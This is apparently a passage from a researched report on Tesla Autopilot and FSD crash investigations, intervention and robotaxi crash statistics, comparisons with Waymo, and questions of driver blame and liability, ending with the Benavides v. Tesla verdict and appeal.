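| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

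More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds to react. Few of these crashes seem to have resulted from errors too sudden for anyone to correct, though Koopman is right to worry about such errors. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

In 145 crashes, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road while Autopilot was steering. These are less clearly cases of a driver failing to catch an error, because once the car slid it was often too late to correct it. The driver's mistake was using Autopilot in those conditions, which Tesla advised against but didn't prevent.

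The other 111 crashes began when drivers switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident. A firm enough tug on the wheel cancelled the steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, 43 happened within five seconds. The system may have worked as designed while the driver misunderstood which tasks it was still handling. Counting only the system's errors and the share that drivers miss would overlook this danger.

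NHTSA blamed the crashes on a mismatch between how much Autopilot did and how little its controls required of the driver. Drivers crashed even while meeting Tesla's monitoring requirements. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then turned its own steering off, whereas other makers' systems let drivers steer and then resumed. Tesla's design therefore discouraged the shared steering that Victor and colleagues recommend.

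In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings and reduce confusion about which driver-assist features were on. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

### Red lights, glare and FSD

The Autopilot findings may not apply to FSD (Supervised), which has different software and handles junctions as well as highways. NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The agency was examining whether the system can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond properly. Drivers may also have trouble seeing in these conditions.

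In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into 58 reports of the system breaking traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Investigators asked, among other things, whether drivers got enough warning to intervene. A driver approaching a red light can prepare to brake, but if the car stops and then pulls away while the light is still red, she may have only a second or two to react.

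Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect, and some investigations find little. NHTSA examined complaints that Teslas braked suddenly for no reason and closed the investigation, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but noted that this didn't rule out a defect. Unneeded braking may still be deadly in rare cases. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped completely on freeways before other vehicles hit them. Such a stop could be an error, but some systems stop the car on purpose when a driver ignores every warning.

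### The fatal crashes in the 2026 filings

Tesla's reports to NHTSA for July 2026 include four fatal crashes that killed seven people. In each report, Tesla confirmed that a driver-assist system had been engaged. One of the crashes happened in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, at about 12:45 a.m. on July 12. Lambert reported that a Model 3 in use as a ride-hailing car turned left in front of an oncoming motorcycle, and that both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died.

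The public can't learn much more from the filing itself because Tesla blacks out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was one the system was meant for. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has withheld the description in 99.9% of its filings, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert identifies crashes by matching the city, vehicle, speed and time in each filing to local news stories.

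He has used this method to link several more deaths to the systems. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) describes the death of a 29-year-old mother whose Model Y left a highway in Alabama. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a man died when a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal crashes.

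The matches show that these people died in crashes where a system was in use, which the public hadn't known, but not that the system caused the crashes. Because the software version is blacked out, readers often can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD (Supervised). They also can't tell whether the driver was overriding part of the system, like the driver in the Benavides case, who had his foot on the accelerator. The Maryland driver may have trusted the system to yield, or may have pressed the accelerator himself. Tesla presumably has data that would help answer this, so the redactions are a good reason to distrust confident claims from either side, including Tesla's.

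### Why the files can't settle the total

Tesla had filed 2,439 crash reports by the end of 2025, about 85% of the industry's total, and Ford had filed 35. The gap is partly because Teslas automatically send data on many crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes. Tesla's count is also incomplete, because its cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device goes off, which happens in about 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA therefore didn't base its case against Autopilot on comparisons of makers' totals.

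Even a complete set of crash files would leave out the crashes a system prevented. If a system prevented 300 crashes by keeping tired drivers in their lanes and caused 200 others, investigators would have files on the 200 but not the 300. The files also leave out successful interventions, so investigators can't tell from them how many of the system's errors drivers caught.

It is also hard to say which of the investigated crashes would not have happened without the systems. Mountain View is the clearest case, since the car steered itself out of its lane. Even there, the driver's injuries were worse because nobody had repaired the barrier's crash cushion after an earlier crash. The Philadelphia driver had drunk so much that she might well have crashed in an ordinary car, but without the system she might also have looked at her phone less or not driven at all.

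Crash investigation files can establish that a particular danger exists and that people knew about it. After 2016, nobody at Tesla or NHTSA could reasonably be surprised that a driver using Autopilot might fail to react to a crossing truck. A manufacturer can't rebut that evidence by citing a lower crash total, though the same crashes don't show that roads have become more dangerous. The NTSB doubts that driver-assist systems improve safety, and it cites Cicchino's comparison of crash rates as well as its own cases.

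### How the cases compare with the driver studies

Both the crash files and the experiments show that people often fail to act on a hazard they have time to avoid. Holding the wheel does not reliably prevent this. In 2022, NHTSA found that many drivers who crashed with Autopilot on had been holding the wheel as Tesla required, Fortune reported. On the Swedish test track, holding the wheel made no detectable difference. In crashes at emergency scenes, the scene would have been visible for eight seconds on average, but Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. That was too late for a driver who relied on the car to signal trouble.

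The track and road crashes differ mainly in where the drivers were looking. Nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle on the track were watching it and expected the car to react. In Mountain View, Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia, a phone or screen had probably distracted the driver. Distraction may therefore matter more on real roads than the track experiments suggest, which is mildly encouraging because better cameras can detect more of it. But investigators can find evidence of phone use more easily than evidence that a driver wrongly expected the car to react, especially when the driver is dead. Some of the Autopilot drivers who held the wheel and did nothing may therefore have been watching the hazard.

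The Delray Beach crash also shows that a lapse doesn't have to build up during a trip. The car stopped detecting the driver's hands about two seconds after he switched Autopilot on, far too soon for boredom to explain it. Studies that follow drivers for a month suggest a more plausible explanation, that drivers bring habits from earlier trips.

Investigators usually infer overreliance. The NTSB didn't get to interview either BlueCruise driver, and inferred it mainly from where they were looking and the warnings they had received. People also study navigation screens in cars with no automation, so the San Antonio record can't show that BlueCruise made the driver look away more. Filmed studies of ordinary driving are better evidence on that point, and in most of them experienced users did more things unrelated to driving with the system on than off.

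## How the systems perform without the driver's help

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that the company almost felt comfortable letting people text while FSD (Supervised) drives, Reuters reported. He added that Tesla would first look closely at its safety statistics. But those statistics are crash rates for the driver and the system together, so they don't show how well the system would drive alone. The available evidence for that is how often drivers take over and what happens when a company removes the driver.

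### How often drivers take over

*2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) describes a road test by AAA, the American motoring association. Researchers drove five cars with driver-assist systems through heavy traffic on Los Angeles highways, averaging 342 miles in each. Something went wrong every 3.2 miles, and the researchers intervened every 3.8 miles. The most common problem was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in front of the car. Hands-off systems had a problem every 7.2 miles, and hands-on systems had one every 2.3 miles.

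In an earlier test, AAA found a problem only every 8 miles, according to The Times Leader's *AAA finds active driving assistance systems do less to assist drivers* (2020). AAA deliberately chose congested roads in 2025, so the difference doesn't mean that the systems got worse.

Tesla doesn't publish how often its customers intervene, so the best long-run figures for FSD come from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their drives. It separates critical disengagements, roughly those that owners made for safety, from the rest. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted these figures in June 2026:

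| FSD version | Miles between critical disengagements |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14, all releases | about 1,950 |

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have had about 94 critical disengagements a year with the oldest version in the table and about six with version 14.

Version 15 of Tesla's FSD began reaching customers on November 21, 2026. Tesla says it improves the critical intervention rate 25-fold, but hasn't published the rate itself. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites an Electrek estimate that a 25-fold improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. Roth estimates that Waymo's cars had reached the equivalent of about 48,000 miles when the company removed its safety drivers, and projected in June that FSD would reach that level around 2031. If Tesla's claim and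 Electrek's estimate are both right, FSD reached it five months after Roth made that projection.

The tracker's history is a reason to wait for more data. The first release of version 14 appeared to go 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, but that figure came from a handful of early users and fell sharply as more people logged drives. Roth shows that most of the drop was a statistical artefact, since a single critical disengagement can halve the figure when few miles have been logged.

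Former Tesla employees describe less steady progress. Reuters interviewed nine who had labelled video from customers' cars to train the software. Two large screens in their Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, and one of the nine recalled that the number "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Each update made some behaviour better and some worse. Two of the nine described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks.

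Labellers see only the clips that managers assign to them, many of which show failures, and Reuters did not view the videos. But a screen in the office would have displayed the same number whatever clips they were watching. Their accounts can also be reconciled with the tracker, because they describe the period around the June 2025 launch of Tesla's robotaxis, before version 14, and the tracker shows no progress between versions 11.4.4 and 12.6.4. The software can also get worse from one month to the next even if it improves a lot over several years. Roth found that one release of version 14 was worse than its predecessor, although critical disengagements didn't increase.

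### Why the counts mislead

In 2024, three figures for how far nearly the same software drove between interventions differed by a factor of 13. Electrek reported that AMCI Testing, an independent automotive testing firm, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 and intervened every 13 miles on average. Owners on the tracker who had version 12.5.1 disengaged it every 31 miles on average, but critical disengagements occurred only every 174 miles. Different routes and more cautious drivers could explain part of the gap between AMCI's figure and the owners' figures. The gap between the owners' two figures depends entirely on which disengagements count as critical.

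AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024) called for rules that define failures and interventions. California similarly requires companies that test self-driving cars to report when a safety driver takes over. Chen and Shladover (2024) found in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that the state hadn't defined these events precisely enough for companies to report them uniformly.

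In AAA's test, the researcher at the wheel decided whether the car had handled a situation adequately, according to Automotive Fleet. Of the 451 interventions, 71 happened because the car had stopped in a queue and didn't set off again, which is annoying but unlikely to kill anyone. CleanTechnica's *What Tesla Full Self Driving V14 Still Can't Do* (2026) quotes an owner who regularly presses the accelerator at stop signs because the car waits 1.5 seconds longer than he would. Counting every time he touched a pedal would make his car look very bad, even though he almost never has to intervene for safety.

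Even a critical intervention may not have prevented a crash. Roth divides Tesla's figure of one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles by the tracker's 1,950 miles, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major collision. How safe the machine would be alone depends on how many of those 2,700 takeovers prevented another major collision. (The table assumes that the collisions which happen now would still happen.)

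| Critical disengagements that prevented a major collision | The machine alone would have one every |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 19,000 miles |
| 1 in 100 | 188,000 miles |
| 1 in 400 | 680,000 miles |

The last row is close to the national benchmark of about 700,000 miles. So version 14 could be nearly as safe as an average driver or more than thirty times worse, and we can't tell which from the tracker. Tesla could narrow the range by using its recordings to simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened.

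Better software also takes more miles to test. AMCI drove another 1,000 miles with a newer version in 2026, in fair weather. Cannon (2026) reports in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* that the testers were highly impressed by the software's control of the car, but that it still made navigation errors, some of which required takeovers. If a system averages 1,950 miles between critical disengagements, there is a 60% chance that a 1,000-mile test will include none. If it averages 50,000 miles, the chance is 98%. Testers would need to drive about 150,000 miles without a critical disengagement to be reasonably sure that version 15 is as good as Electrek's estimate suggests.

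### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of FSD. When they started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, each had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat who could take control, and other monitors watched remotely. By mid-January 2026, the robotaxis had crashed 14 times in roughly 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compares this rate with Tesla's figure for human drivers, which is one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

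"Four times worse" is probably too harsh. Tesla counts a minor collision in customers' cars only if the car's speed changes by at least about 5 miles per hour. In two of the five latest crashes, a robotaxi backed into something at 1 or 2 miles per hour, so those crashes could hardly have met that threshold. Another was a collision with a heavy truck at 4 miles per hour. But one robotaxi drove straight into a fixed object at 17 miles per hour, and all 14 crashes happened despite the monitors, who may have prevented others.

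In January 2026, Tesla began removing the monitors from the cars. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports up to September, over nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 80,000 miles. It also counts 19 crashes with a monitor aboard since July 2025.

Tesla's head of AI said on a July 2026 earnings call that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). The federal reports list three driverless crashes in May and three in June, so Tesla evidently didn't consider those notable. Motorhead stresses that driverless crashes then surged to 15 in August and September. But if the 380,000 figure and the later total of 2 million miles are both right, the cars drove roughly 1.6 million of those miles after the July call, and crashes per mile probably fell.

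These results may not apply to customers' cars, which have to drive on roads that nobody has prepared them for. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla spent months filming and labelling the Austin streets before the launch, and that staff trained the software on particular manoeuvres on particular roads. They said Tesla couldn't do this on a broad scale.

### When a robotaxi crash counts

Robotaxi companies report many events that a private driver wouldn't. In September 2026, for example, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalisation, using the categories in the federal report.

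The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Only four happened in driverless service, all at about 8 kilometres per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in higher-speed trials with a test driver aboard.

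To make a fairer comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. Federal rules have since raised the damage threshold for reporting, so the share is probably higher now. Companies still report more fully than private drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

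Tesla's driverless cars could look better or worse than human drivers, depending on how many of their 24 crashes were serious enough to report to the police. If 22% were, the cars had about 2.6 such crashes per million miles, and if half were, they had 6. Human drivers in Austin had 3.5 per million miles on ordinary streets in 2024. In many of its reports, Tesla redacts the descriptions that would help settle this, and it publishes too little about its mileage for anyone to compare crash rates city by city.

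### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car by June 2026. On its safety website, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
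| Injured pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injured cyclist | 86% fewer |
| Injured motorcyclist | 82% fewer |

The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo excludes freeways from them and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figures to account for unreported crashes, but this correction is only an estimate.

Waymo's researchers published similar results in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, based on 56.7 million miles. They reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

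Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS rather than Waymo but relied on Waymo's mileage data, also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven very little, its cars had slightly more crashes than human drivers.

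Some of the benefit may come from how the comparison was made. The human benchmarks include drunk drivers and old cars, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car. In the 64 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting, about half of the Waymo vehicles were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. But empty cars can't explain why so few pedestrians are hurt, or why Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

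Waymo's driverless cars also compare well with supervised cars. Their airbags deploy about 0.05 times per million miles. Teslas using FSD (Supervised) had 0.14 to 0.60 major collisions per million miles off the highway, depending on the type of road, even with drivers correcting the software. The comparison is inexact because the cities and speeds differ, and airbags may deploy less often in empty cars. Still, these rates make it hard to assume that a car with a person watching is safer than one without.

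### What remote staff can do

Waymo's remote assistants advise a car when it is stuck or its software can't determine what to do, such as how to get past a blocked lane. The software continues to control the steering and brakes. A supervising driver must brake for a child the car hasn't detected, but a remote assistant can't be relied on to do so.

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, include no crashes with a remote operator driving.

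Tesla's software shouldn't be blamed for a crash that happened while a person was driving, although it had needed help. The bigger problem is the trips that didn't end in a crash, because Tesla hasn't published how often remote staff intervene. Reuters reported that Tesla's remote monitors could take control, and that labellers in Utah could see on video when they did. If remote staff still watch cars that have no monitor aboard, some of Tesla's 2 million driverless miles were supervised.

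### Whether the driver can stop watching

Chen and Shladover's comparison of crash rates in San Francisco shows why a good supervised record isn't enough to judge how a system performs alone. Self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. Without safety drivers, Waymo's cars crashed less often than Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. The supervised figure pools several companies, so it couldn't have shown which one was ready to operate without safety drivers. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to draw conclusions about safety.

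The same applies to Tesla's most impressive supervised test. In its European evidence file, Tesla reports that its engineers drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD (Supervised) in eight countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. At the rate Tesla gives for human drivers, they would have three or four minor collisions from all causes over that distance. This is a good result for the system and a trained engineer together, but it doesn't show how many crashes the engineers prevented.

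A low crash rate for the driver and system together is very weak evidence that people can text or sleep while the car drives. A low rate of necessary interventions on the same roads, followed by a driverless trial in which nobody can take over remotely, would be much better evidence. The trial has to be long. Average drivers would have about three major collisions in Tesla's roughly 2 million driverless miles, so even a perfect record would barely show that its cars are no worse than average. Waymo has driven more than a hundred times as far without a driver.

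A falling intervention rate still matters. Between version 12.5.1 and version 14, the distance between critical disengagements on the tracker grew from 174 miles to about 1,950, an elevenfold improvement. The logs come from volunteers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If dangerous errors became rarer at the same pace, drivers would have to miss eleven times as large a share of them to cancel the gain. Tesla's file also shows that collision rates with FSD (Supervised) fell from one year to the next on roads other than highways, so at least some of the progress seems to have reduced collisions.

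The progress also matters to people outside the car. Pedestrians probably depend on the driver's attention much less often with version 14 than with older versions, though the driver still has to watch the road.

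## Whether the supervising driver can fairly be held responsible

Several of the drivers in the NTSB's crash investigations had probably been looking at a phone or screen, which makes them easier to blame than a driver who was paying attention.

Suppose a woman is using a hands-free driver-assist system on a two-lane road at 40 miles per hour. Her eyes are on the road and her hands are in her lap, as the system allows. Without warning, the car swerves towards a cyclist two seconds away. She notices almost at once, but takes a moment to realise that the car isn't steering around something, and reaches the wheel too late to stop it from killing the cyclist.

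Few people would have reacted faster than the driver did. The Super Cruise drivers whom Gershon and colleagues studied took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, even with an alert. But she was using a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise, so she was responsible for correcting the swerve.

A driver-assist system that reduces crashes overall may still wrong drivers by giving them a task that people do badly and leaving them with the blame when they fail. This can be true even if fewer crashes also mean that fewer drivers are blamed. Suppose manual driving leads to 100 crashes, 80 of which are the driver's fault. With the system there are 60 crashes, and the police blame the driver for 50 of them, including 15 in which the driver doesn't deserve it because nobody could have reacted in time.

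### A duty needs a real chance

In "Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles" (2015), the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin thought the law could hold a car's user liable because she had a duty to watch the road and intervene, but only if she had a real chance to prevent the crash. If she had no such chance, blaming her inattention for somebody's death is a kind of defamation, because it accuses her of something she didn't do.

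By this test, the driver in the example isn't to blame. A real chance is a matter of degree, and perhaps ten attentive drivers in a hundred would have straightened the wheel in time. But a duty to supervise requires a reasonable effort, and she made one. If she had been reading her phone, we could blame her for neglecting that duty. We still couldn't be confident that her neglect caused the cyclist's death, since he would probably have died anyway.

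The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish explains why people may still blame the attentive driver. She calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, summarises the idea as disproportionate blame for people with limited control.

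The driver in the example fits this description. She could override the steering at any time, which would look like full control in a police report, but she had very little control in the two seconds that mattered. Elish's idea is less useful for deciding how much blame is proportionate, because a person can be a moral crumple zone and still deserve part of the blame. Prosecutors charged Uber's operator and not the company after the Tempe crash, but the operator had also been streaming a television show.

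Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) ask instead whether the system was under meaningful human control. They set two conditions, which George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, apply to driver-assist systems:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the relevant people, such as the driver's wish not to hit anyone.
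- **Tracing:** responsibility for that behaviour leads back to at least one person, who must understand what the system can do and what its effects are likely to be.

The swerve fails the tracking condition, because nobody had a reason to steer at a cyclist. The car and driver together might have met it if the driver could reliably correct such errors, but two seconds isn't enough time for that. Whether the tracing condition is met is less clear. The driver may have read a warning that the car can swerve suddenly, but she couldn't have known when it would, or done much about it. An engineer who knew how often the software swerved and approved its release is a better candidate for responsibility. If no one at the company knew how often it swerved, there may be no one to hold responsible.

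Neither condition depends on the crash total, so a system that halves crashes could still fail both. Design can help meet them, though. George and colleagues had 24 people supervise a simulated car that silently steered towards a motorcyclist. The more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. Drivers also said they felt less in control when the wheel resisted them. The study is preliminary, and its participants were students and researchers aged 23 to 36, but a wheel that resists the driver uses up some of her two seconds.

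### She chose to switch it on

Mütze, writing for ETSC, argues that it is unfair to leave drivers responsible for Level 2 systems. The system does nearly all the driving. The driver must monitor it, an additional task that nobody taught her when she learned to drive and that people do badly over long periods. Her responsibility then becomes an argument for accepting a less capable system, since she is there to handle what it can't. In a Mercedes with a Level 3 system, responsibility shifts to the system while it is driving.

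The system's share of the driving doesn't determine whether the driver can fairly be held responsible. A lifeguard does none of the swimming and is still responsible for watching the pool. But lifeguards are trained and swap places before their attention fades, and a sensible employer doesn't give them a pool too large to watch. The supervising driver has none of these advantages. This seems to be the stronger part of Mütze's argument, and it would apply even if the driver did half the steering.

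The usual reply is that the driver chose to switch the system on, the car warned her to pay attention, and she could have switched it off. Reuters reported that Tesla has often cited its disclaimers when people sue it over serious accidents.

A driver who was warned to supervise the system can fairly be blamed for a crash if he was reading the news at 70 miles per hour. The case for blaming an attentive driver is much weaker, because a warning that the car may swerve doesn't give her any more time to correct it. If her fault was switching the system on, then every other owner who did so is equally at fault, including those who got home safely. A maker that advertises the system as safer than manual driving also can't easily say that she was reckless to use it. Nor can the driver's decision to use the system count as consent from a cyclist the car hits.

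A driver's choice to use the system may still be a reason for her to pay something, since she benefits from it and it exposes other people to risk. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin thought that users of autonomous cars could fairly share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, because a user whose car kills somebody has done the same as all the others and been less lucky. The driver would then be financially responsible without being accused of wrongdoing.

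### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that the public tends to blame the driver. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controlled the car, and a second was supposed to correct the first one's mistakes. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on a 100-point scale.

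When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants mainly blamed the one that made it, but when both did, they blamed the human more. A machine that drove badly received a blame score of 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases.

The size of the effect varied a great deal:

| Experiment (both human and machine err) | Participants | Extra points of blame for the human |
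|---|---|---|
| First online study | 786 | 16.9 |
| Second online study | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Crash described in a realistic news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| News article, representative sample of Americans | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last experiment is the best guide to public opinion. Its gap of 2.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small and hardly suggests that ordinary people consider the machine blameless.

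Awad and colleagues also didn't vary whether the human had time to act. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to the swerve. They told 250 people about a car that suddenly signalled its driver to take over, and a driver who then failed to prevent a crash. In one version the driver was paying full attention, and in others the driver was looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

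Participants assigned the attentive driver only about 10 points less responsibility than the distracted ones, and they held drivers far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to intervene, but did not blame them less. Blaming the driver who was reading the news is reasonable, since she had made herself less able to intervene. Blaming the driver whose mind wandered is harder to defend, because minds wander when there is nothing to do, and blaming the driver who was watching all along is the hardest to defend. Even the attentive driver received a request to take over, which drivers don't get when the car swerves without warning.

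Newer results are mixed. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested the tracking and tracing conditions with a story about hospital software that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. When the software failed the conditions, participants blamed its designers and the hospital's board more, but their blame of the nurse who operated it did not change. They also blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or only step in when necessary. If people judge drivers the same way, showing that a system was badly designed may add to the maker's blame without reducing the driver's.

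### Benavides v. Tesla

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when driver and machine had both failed. A federal jury in Miami decided such a case in August 2025. Until then, Tesla had never faced a significant finding of liability at a trial over Autopilot, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

George McGee bought a Model S in early 2019, partly to help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened on April 25, 2019. McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road, when he pressed the accelerator. This raised his speed from Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour to 62 but left the automatic steering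 on. He received a message that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The road ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was badly injured.

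McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. So he had a real chance to prevent the crash, and he knew that stopping at signs was his job.

The victims' side argued that this didn't excuse Tesla. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already done enough to be locked out once and was one chime away from another lockout. Tesla had recorded all this without seriously restricting his use of the feature. Tesla wrote in its manual that the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he could still use it on Card Sound Road.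 After the 2016 crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better, but Tesla didn't respond.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the victims' side said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber objects that these weren't standard in 2019, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end crashes. The point about braking is fair, but General Motors was already selling Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera.

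Tesla's best argument was that the crash might have happened without Autopilot. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without it, and that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But one of those experts, Mary Cummings, thought Tesla's 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from using Autopilot that day.

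There was also a dispute about what McGee had expected the car to do. He accepted that it couldn't drive itself but had believed it would stop for a parked car. According to Tesla North, he testified at the trial that Autopilot "failed him". Much like the drivers on the Swedish test track, he seems to have known the rules and still expected the car to prevent a crash.

### The verdict and the appeal

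Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let the jury consider defective design, failure to warn and punitive damages, and wrote that jurors could reasonably find "reckless disregard of human life", Fortune reported.

The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and most of it to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

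How much Tesla will pay depends partly on a pre-trial agreement that limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla interprets the limit as three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The victims' side interprets it as three times the full $129 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

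Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award or at least reduce the punitive part, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

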